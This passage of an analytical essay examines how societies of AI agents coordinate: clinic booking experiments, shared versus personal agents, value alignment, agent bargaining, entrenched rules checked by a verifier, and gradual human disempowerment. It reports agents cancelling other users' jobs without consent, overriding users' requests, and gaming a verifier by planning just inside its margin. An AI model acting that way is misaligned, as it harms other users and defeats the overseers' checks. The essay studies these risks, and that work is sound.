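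The contrast with the 2019 experiment probably has several causes. The GPT-4o bots could talk, they were unusually generous, and players saw what both candidates would have returned. The bots also all ran on the same model with the same instructions, so the label "bot" predicted how a candidate would behave. In an open system, the same label would cover both honest and exploitative agents. People would learn more from a label that also identified the operator and linked to the agent's record.

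Users who voluntarily disclose that an AI agent represents them are at a disadvantage against those who do not. In *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), Petrova reports research in which people became less trusting, fair and cooperative towards someone who let an AI decide for them. When they were unsure whether an AI was involved, they behaved normally, and many secretly used one themselves. A rule that applies to everyone removes the disadvantage of disclosing, and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure of AI involvement. A platform could also label agents' messages automatically.

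Disclosure is justified even if people cooperate less with an agent once they know it is one. A person who doesn't know she is dealing with an agent cannot decide whether to ask for a human or how far to trust a promise. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 strengthens the case, since it suggests that agents that communicate well and keep their word can regain the cooperation they lose by disclosing.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

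Paliskara and colleagues studied four settings: the overnight computing budget, the full clinic, a merge queue in which programmers' agents tried to get fixes into shared software before a deadline, and group bookings of meals, trips and accommodation. They tested up to five models in a total of 77 scenarios. In the computing budget setting, separate agents did far worse than a single agent serving all the users, which the researchers call a coordinator.

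In the merge queue, teams of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 agents achieved 81% and 78% of the best possible value, while their coordinators achieved 92% and 93%. The teams often merged fixes in the wrong order. Teams of both models reached 97% when everyone knew which fixes mattered most and a team lead announced that the last one would have to wait.

In the group bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish or paying more than an equal share so that others could pay less. Some requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of medication. Coordinators fulfilled these requests about twice as often as teams.

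The usual problem was timing. Among team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of runs, but the request had entered that agent's working context in time in only 47% to 67%. Teams honoured 56% to 68% of the requests that arrived in time, but only 19% to 36% of the rest.

A user's right to correct an agent is of little use if the agent can act before the correction arrives. Letting only one agent place the order did not help. A platform rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages worked much better. When the researchers repeated runs in which teams had failed, Opus 5 teams honoured 73% of the requests with this rule and 46% without it. For Sonnet 5 teams, the rule raised the rate from 30% to 62%.

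### How far loyalty is to blame

Agents putting their own users first may not explain these failures. In the computing-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents did cancel or shrink other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, possibly because an agent stopped a less important job to make room for a more important one. That would raise the total even though it wronged a user.

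In the clinic, the agents often pushed less hard than perfectly loyal agents would have. The calendar was full, so booking an urgent patient meant moving a routine one. When Opus 5 teams missed an urgent patient's deadline, the agent had usually offered a later day instead of moving someone else's appointment. Sonnet 5 agents more often suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department.

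Zhu and colleagues advise designers to prioritize preventing harmful actions, partly because research suggests that failures to act damage trust less than harmful actions do. At the clinic, however, the harm to patients came from failures to act. Designers should therefore rank errors by the harm they do as well as by how users react.

Agents can also fail together when cooperating would require no sacrifice. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between service A, which could complete six jobs, and service B, which could complete two. A shared record showed that A had started working again. In all 24 trials of one condition, every Claude Haiku agent chose A, which left three jobs undone and B idle. Any agent that switched to B would have raised its chance of success from two in three to certainty.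 The agents had identical instructions and could not see each other's choices, so they all made the same choice.

Loyalty would probably do more damage where interests conflict more sharply. Paliskara and colleagues designed their scenarios to allow useful compromises, and did not tell any agent to exaggerate its user's needs.

### Scarce clinic appointments

Suppose a clinic has two appointments left today, at 9 am and 4 pm. Emil has a painful eye and must see a doctor before noon. Dora has an infected cut and needs to come in today. Farah wants to discuss a repeat prescription and could wait a week.

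If each patient has an agent and the clinic books on a first-come basis, Farah's agent may call first and take 9 am. Dora's agent then takes 4 pm and Emil gets nothing. Farah's agent has served her well, and it may have no information about Emil. A shared agent with information on all three cases would give Emil 9 am, Dora 4 pm and Farah an appointment next week. It would also remove the advantage of having a faster agent or one that bargains better.

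This is the main case for a shared agent, and the clinic experiment partly supports it. When facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls, often through different people, the coordinator did better than the team with each of the five models tested. With GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the coordinator booked 93% of urgent patients in time and rebooked the patients it had moved, compared with 57% for the team. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the team using the same model reached 93% and the coordinator 97%.

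Farah cannot expect a shared agent to take her side as a personal agent would, so she needs some assurance that it applies the same rule to everyone. The shared agent also has to decide whom to believe. If it allocates appointments by urgency rather than first come, first served, Farah gains by claiming to be in pain, so someone, perhaps a nurse, has to check such claims.

Privacy is another objection to a shared agent, because it collects everyone's medical details in one place. If Farah asks why she has to wait, a careless answer could reveal Emil's condition. Separate agents do not automatically protect privacy either. In the experiment, they could message one another and used shared patient notes, and in a real clinic any of those messages or notes could leak information.

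Whoever runs the shared agent also gains power over all the patients. The clinic could favour those who bring in more money, and no patient would see enough of the bookings to notice. A single error could affect everyone. A personal agent can challenge the decision for Farah, which is a reason to keep personal agents even if they don't make the bookings.

The two designs can be combined. Each patient's agent could send the clinic only a deadline and a level of urgency that a nurse has confirmed. A program would then assign appointments by a published rule, with urgent patients first, in order of their deadlines. Emil would get 9 am and Dora 4 pm. Farah's agent could check that two urgent patients came before her without learning who they were, and could appeal to a receptionist if it detected a possible mistake.

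The experiment suggests that common rules and records can replace much of what a shared agent does. Opus 5 teams did better without private messages than with them (81% compared with 70%), since they could still read the shared notes and the calendar. The firm booking instructions that lifted the Opus 5 team above its coordinator also raised the Sonnet 5 team's success rate from 65% to 92%. The Sonnet 5 coordinator achieved 74% without these instructions, but it might have improved with them too.

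Those agents followed the instructions because the researchers wrote their prompts. A real clinic could not instruct its patients' agents, so its booking software would have to enforce the rule, for example by holding an urgent appointment until the nurse confirms. The clinic would also need to protect patients who lose their appointments. The researchers counted a booking as successful if the displaced patient got another appointment, whether or not that patient had agreed to move. A fairer system would first ask for volunteers and let patients refuse if they had a good reason.

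## Keeping agent societies in line with societal values

A patient's agent cannot decide which patients the clinic should see first, because it works for only one of them. Somebody has to decide that medical need matters more than speed, money or loyalty, make that a rule, and check whether the booking system follows it.

### Instructions, preferences, norms and societal values

When Farah tells her agent to book the clinic's earliest appointment, she is giving an instruction. But she would happily wait a week to see her usual doctor, which is a preference whether or not she mentions it. Other patients expect people with minor problems to let emergencies go first, and they complain about anyone who doesn't, so this is a norm. A societal value, such as fair access to medical care, is something a society wants its shared systems to protect or promote, as expressed through processes it accepts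 as legitimate.

These can conflict. An agent that follows Farah's instruction will go against her preference. A norm can also violate a societal value. If everyone at the clinic expects regular patients to go first, that norm may be very stable even though newcomers get worse care.

*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes between aligning an AI system with instructions, with intentions, with preferences and with values. It sorts values into three tiers, with higher tiers constraining lower ones. At the clinic, a ban on ethnic discrimination would belong to the macro tier, which covers universal values. National rules on medical confidentiality would belong to the meso tier, which covers the values of countries, cultures and industries. The clinic's own promise to see children on the same day would belong to the micro tier.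 The scheme leaves out individuals' values, so it cannot be used to decide how much Farah's own wishes should count.

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that the papers' definitions of value alignment varied widely and were often shallow. McKinlay and colleagues define alignment as an ongoing process in which people and agents apply abstract values in different contexts and balance the demands of different groups, so under this definition designers cannot complete alignment before launch.

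### The argument from serving each user

Societal values might need no separate attention if good personal agents served society automatically. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, makes a strong case for such agents, though with limits on what they may do. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap. In its simplest form, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

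1. Many conflicts persist because the people affected cannot cheaply find each other, agree on terms and enforce them.
2. Personal agents will make all of this cheap.
3. Each agent knows what its user wants and represents it faithfully.
4. Everyone affected by a decision has such an agent.
5. Nobody accepts a deal that leaves them worse off.
6. Agents will therefore find deals that benefit everyone affected.

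In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's agent wants to use a street where a child has asthma, and the residents' agents charge for entry. Suppose the residents put the harm at $8. If the shortcut would save $5, the truck takes another route. If it would save $12, the truck can pay $10 and both sides gain. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK research agency ARIA, similarly envisions agents as people's faithful representatives.

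The first difficulty is harm to outsiders. If the truck takes the next street and nobody there has an agent, the fumes move to people who get nothing in return. Agents also imposed on people who did have agents when Paliskara and colleagues had teams of them arrange group meals and trips. At least one agent overrode another user's special request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. Agents built on Claude also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their runs, according to an AI judge whose verdicts the researchers did not check against human judgments.

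People without agents can fare much worse. In one version of the clinic experiment, some GPT-5.6 Terra agents stopped responding. At least 63 urgent patients called back, got no answer, and did not get an appointment in time.

Unequal agents also weaken the argument, because the stronger agents in Project Deal got better prices. Krier expects good agents to become cheap, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But equal agents would not make their users equally rich. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute at a low price because the farmer needs cash now.

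Agents can also fail their own users. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. Adding one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made most of them choose the same road. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In a group of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. The mixed group had a shorter average journey than agents alone, but that average doesn't show that the delay fell mainly on the agents.

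The argument from serving each user is therefore sound only under demanding conditions: everyone affected has a capable agent, the agents don't all make the same mistake, and the parties start from fair rights. Deciding who initially has a right to clean air is itself a decision about societal values, and Krier accepts that it cannot be settled by bargaining.

### Building values into a system

Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s, is a method for considering values throughout a design project. In the conceptual work, designers identify the people affected and the values at stake. In the empirical work, they find out what those people want and how they behave. In the technical work, they examine which features support or obstruct the values. At the clinic, designers should count patients who book by phone among the people affected, even though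 those patients never use the software.

Pablo Noriega, Mark d'Inverno and colleagues adapted this approach to online institutions where people and software agents interact. Their "conscientious design" requires thoroughness (the system works as it should), mindfulness (it respects its users) and responsibility (it accounts for its effects on everyone else).

These methods help designers find the relevant values, but not decide how to arrange the agents. In *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems*, Pesare, Hose and colleagues (2026) argue that checking only the final output is too late, because a leaked or biased detail may already have influenced earlier steps. They propose a different architecture for each of three values.

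An agent society can protect privacy by dividing sensitive information among agents. Suppose a patient asks for a blood pressure treatment that he can afford. A medical agent sees only his health records, and a financial agent sees only his finances. Each sends a coordinator a rough answer, such as a price range instead of his income, and the two agents never contact each other.

To support pluralism, agents with different viewpoints debate directly, without a coordinator that could favour one side. A measure of disagreement shows whether they are converging. If they get stuck, the system nudges them towards a compromise, and if that fails, a person sees the remaining positions and decides.

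To promote fairness, an agent must submit a plan before it acts. Specialised guard agents check the plan for particular biases, such as gender or ethnic bias, and refer problems they cannot fix to a human.

Pesare and colleagues illustrate these designs with examples rather than experiments. The designs can also conflict, since a guard may need information that the privacy design withholds to find out whether a plan disadvantages an ethnic group. All three assume that somebody can arrange every agent in the system. In an open system, a designer could apply them only at a point everyone has to use, such as the clinic's booking software.

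### Fair access from statement to test

Suppose the clinic defines fair access as giving patients appointments according to medical need, whether or not they have an AI agent. It could turn this value into a rule that phone calls and agents' requests go into a single queue, ordered by the urgency a nurse has confirmed.

To test the rule, the clinic could compare patients with the same urgency rating. Imagine these results after a month:

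| | Urgent patients | Seen in time |
|---|---|---|
| Booked by an agent | 200 | 190 (95%) |
| Booked by phone | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| All | 300 | 270 (90%) |

This result would meet a target of seeing 90% of urgent patients in time, but it would break a rule that the two groups may differ by at most 5 percentage points. A gap of 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance, even with groups this small. It might arise because agents can book from midnight while the phone line opens at 8 am, in which case the clinic could hold back some appointments until 8 am.

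The test can still miss unfairness. It leaves out callers who gave up waiting for an answer, and it would also leave out patients who explain themselves badly on the phone if nurses underrate their urgency. To catch these cases, the clinic would need to count abandoned calls and recheck a sample of ratings. The clinic also has to use its own judgment to set the 5-point limit, because measurement can't determine it.

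### Human authority over collective goals

Törnberg argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that people should set the goals and acceptable risks while agents choose the methods. In science, for example, a public body could fund progress on a disease and reward validated results, leaving agents to choose which hypotheses to pursue. The strongest argument for this approach is that people keep control of the purpose without having to approve thousands of small steps.

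However, goals and methods are hard to separate. An agent told to shorten waiting times might discourage patients with complicated problems. The hardest objection is that "human authority" may mean a handful of executives or officials. Törnberg replies that whoever holds this authority must answer to the people affected, which requires some way to find out what they want.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit organisation, tried one method by asking about 1,000 Americans which rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles and trained a model on them. About half of their content overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written itself. The new model performed about as well on language and mathematics tests as a model trained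 on Anthropic's own principles, and showed less bias across nine social categories.

The trial shows that a developer can turn public input into working rules without obviously making the model less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public decided the rules, because Anthropic chose how to convert the statements into principles and had no obligation to adopt the result. The participants also came from one country and were writing rules for one chatbot, not for agents that bargain with each other.

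Asking people's agents instead would be cheaper, and Krier suggests that agents could continuously learn their users' political views and deliberate for them. But one sentence in the prompt reversed the votes in Rehm's lake experiment, so whoever writes the agents' prompts could have more influence than the voters.

### Rules entrenched in a constitution

A second answer is to entrench some rules so that the agents bargaining with each other cannot change them. Ghoroghi gives the imagined example of an office building in summer. The electricity grid's agent offers to pay the building to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts between 2 and 4 pm. The operator's agent proposes to use less cooling, and the tenants' agent agrees to let rooms reach 27°C instead of the usual 26°C. An entrenched rule also caps the temperature of occupied rooms at 28°C, to protect people who have no part in the deal, including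 those most vulnerable to heat.

The digital twin that checks every command, which Ghoroghi calls the verifier, predicts 27.5°C on the top floor, with a 1.2-degree margin of error. The temperature could therefore reach 28.7°C, so the verifier rejects the command. The operator's agent then proposes to cool the building in advance and save less power, but still enough to meet the grid's request. The predicted peak is now 26.7°C, or 27.9°C with the margin, so the verifier accepts. The exchange takes 47 seconds.

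The prediction of 27.5°C also exceeded the tenants' agreed limit of 27°C, but the verifier adds the margin of error only when it checks entrenched rules. Ghoroghi reasons that parties to an ordinary agreement can weigh the risk for themselves, while absent people cannot.

The tenants' agent can relax the ordinary limit slightly on its own, but changing the ceiling requires notice, the consent of every class of party and human approval. Ghoroghi would entrench a rule when the worst harm from letting the present parties change it exceeds the worst harm from making it rigid. The best case for a constitution is that it protects people even when all the present parties would gain from harming them. In a city, for example, fairness floors could stop a transport system from sacrificing a few districts to improve its average performance after a disruption.

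The hardest objection concerns legitimacy. Somebody has to choose the ceiling, and Ghoroghi calls 28°C "a political choice, not a physical constant." Tenants may have agents they did not choose, so an agent's consent is weak evidence that the tenants consent. Requiring every class to agree also gives each one a veto, so after a series of hotter summers, landlords could block a lower ceiling that tenants badly need.

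The verifier needs supervision as well. A thermometer will show if a command it wrongly permitted overheats a room, but nobody can measure what a wrongly refused command would have done. Ghoroghi suggests replaying refused commands on a more accurate model and letting people hear appeals.

### Voluntary and decentralised arrangements

Krier would leave most decisions to voluntary bargaining. The strongest argument for this is that bargaining can take account of how much each person cares. A city council has to ban trucks from a street or allow them, whereas agents can admit an urgent delivery and turn away a trivial one. Agents could also help people who are now too scattered to organise. For example, if a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a common price.

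One well-known difficulty is the holdout, a person who demands an excessive price because a deal needs everyone's consent. For a case where a developer needs ten homeowners to agree, Krier proposes that each privately state the lowest payment they would accept, and that software combine these figures into one offer with a common price. Krier argues that exaggerating would not raise anyone's payment and might prevent the deal.

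That is true for most homeowners but not for the one with the highest minimum. If nine would accept $10,000 and the tenth needs $15,000, the lowest price that satisfies everyone is $15,000 each. The tenth homeowner can raise it to $20,000 by claiming to need that much, provided the developer will still pay. As a further remedy, Krier proposes taxing people on the value they claim. With a 2% annual tax, someone who claimed their house was worth $10 million in order to block a project would owe $200,000 a year.

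Ghoroghi cites a theorem that limits how much easier bargaining can help. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each have private information about what a trade is worth to them, no mechanism can in general be voluntary, pay for itself and complete every worthwhile trade. Agents can reduce the time and legal fees involved in bargaining, but they do not remove a user's reason to hide what a deal is worth to them. A public subsidy can overcome the problem in some cases.

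The hardest objection is that some harms should not be allowed at any price. Someone who wants to release a deadly virus is not interested in bargaining, and no payment could compensate the victims. Krier agrees, and would have the state ban such acts as well as enforce contracts and basic rights. In Krier's scheme, an agent serves its user within the provider's terms, and both must stay within the law.

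Krier's scheme can therefore complement the other two approaches. Voluntary bargaining suits deals that affect only the parties, such as a swap of appointments. Protecting people outside a deal from harm requires entrenched rules, which should be chosen by public decision.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that agents might cooperate smoothly, keep every rule and still leave people with less and less influence. The paper starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also have influence because the systems need them. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

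If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. When bus drivers strike today, the buses stop. If agents drove the buses and coordinated well, a city could ignore a protest by its former drivers. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to listen to citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may act on existing harmful incentives more effectively than people do, and that losses in one area spread to others. For instance, a company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for weaker rules. People might eventually be unable to influence what happens to them or even to secure basic necessities. This could happen without AI agents seeking power or conspiring. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes one possible step toward this outcome, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone even though the teams'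 work no longer reflects the values of the people in them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would, unless the AI systems were misaligned. People would still own the companies and machines, so they would receive the income. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%. The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and these leaders would be few enough to coordinate. The notes' guess is that a loss of power by all humans despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

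Owning something or holding an office does not guarantee control. The British government acts in the King's name, though the King has little say in what it does. Similarly, AI systems could loyally serve a ministry while the minister signs whatever they prepare. But kings often fought to keep their power, and today's leaders might too.

The notes also argue that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, because human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. Whether this answers the worry depends on what people want to keep. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. By that definition, people who lived comfortably under goals they could no longer change would still have lost control.

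Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but none that corrects it. They leave out conflict and organised opposition, which have often changed the course of earlier technologies. This is a good reason to doubt that the process would go unopposed. But Kulveit and colleagues expect an AI-run state to be able to predict and prevent protest, so opposition would be most effective while the economy and the state still depended on people.

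The two sides disagree mainly about whether a small elite would keep its power. Either way, the outcome would be bad for the other people affected and for a society that values broad participation.

### Sharing the gains

Krier's proposals for sharing the gains focus on access to agents. Governments could provide a basic agent for people who cannot afford one, much as courts provide public defenders. They could also issue vouchers for important uses such as healthcare and political participation, or give everyone an unrestricted allowance of computing power. Vouchers direct the money to essential needs, but someone has to decide what counts as essential. An unrestricted allowance avoids that decision, but users may run out of credit when they need it most.

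Even a good agent is of limited use to someone with nothing to trade, so Kulveit and colleagues also suggest a progressive tax on income from AI. Suppose AI earns $1,000 a day in a society of 100 people, and five of them own all the AI in equal shares. If a 50% tax were divided equally among all 100 people, each owner would have $105 a day. The other 95 would have $5 each and would depend entirely on whoever set the tax.

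Redistribution can replace people's lost income, but it gives the state economic power over them just when the state needs them less. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". Giving people shares in AI companies would make them less dependent on each year's budget, although they would still rely on the state to protect their property. The tax revenue could also subsidise human participation in important sectors, which would preserve some of the influence people have because they are needed. But this costs more than letting AI do the work, and countries or companies that refused to pay for it would have an advantage.

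### Detecting drift

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures of how much influence people are losing. The economic measures include AI's share of national income, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. The cultural measures include the share of popular content that AI creates. The political measures include the complexity of laws and whether democratic procedures still change outcomes.

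Most of these numbers are ambiguous. If AI writes more of a country's laws, people may have lost control, or they may be getting better help with laws they chose. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish assistance from displacement as an unsolved research question.

The operator of a particular system can repeat the test attached to a stated value, as the clinic would with fair access. A widening gap between patients with and without agents would show drift even if the average improved. But agents may learn to satisfy the test instead of the value. Ghoroghi expects this with the verifier, because agents that know its margin of error can submit plans that stay just inside it. He suggests limiting how often an agent can resubmit a plan and penalising agents whose plans repeatedly produce higher temperatures than predicted.

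A more direct test of control is to change a goal and check the effects. Suppose the people in Ghoroghi's building vote through the proper procedure to lower the ceiling from 28°C to 27°C. An auditor could check whether the written rule changed, whether the verifier began refusing commands that would break the new limit, and whether the rooms stayed cooler. If the rule changed but the temperatures did not, the vote no longer controlled the building. Even perfect compliance with the old ceiling would not show whether the tenants' proposals ever reached a vote.
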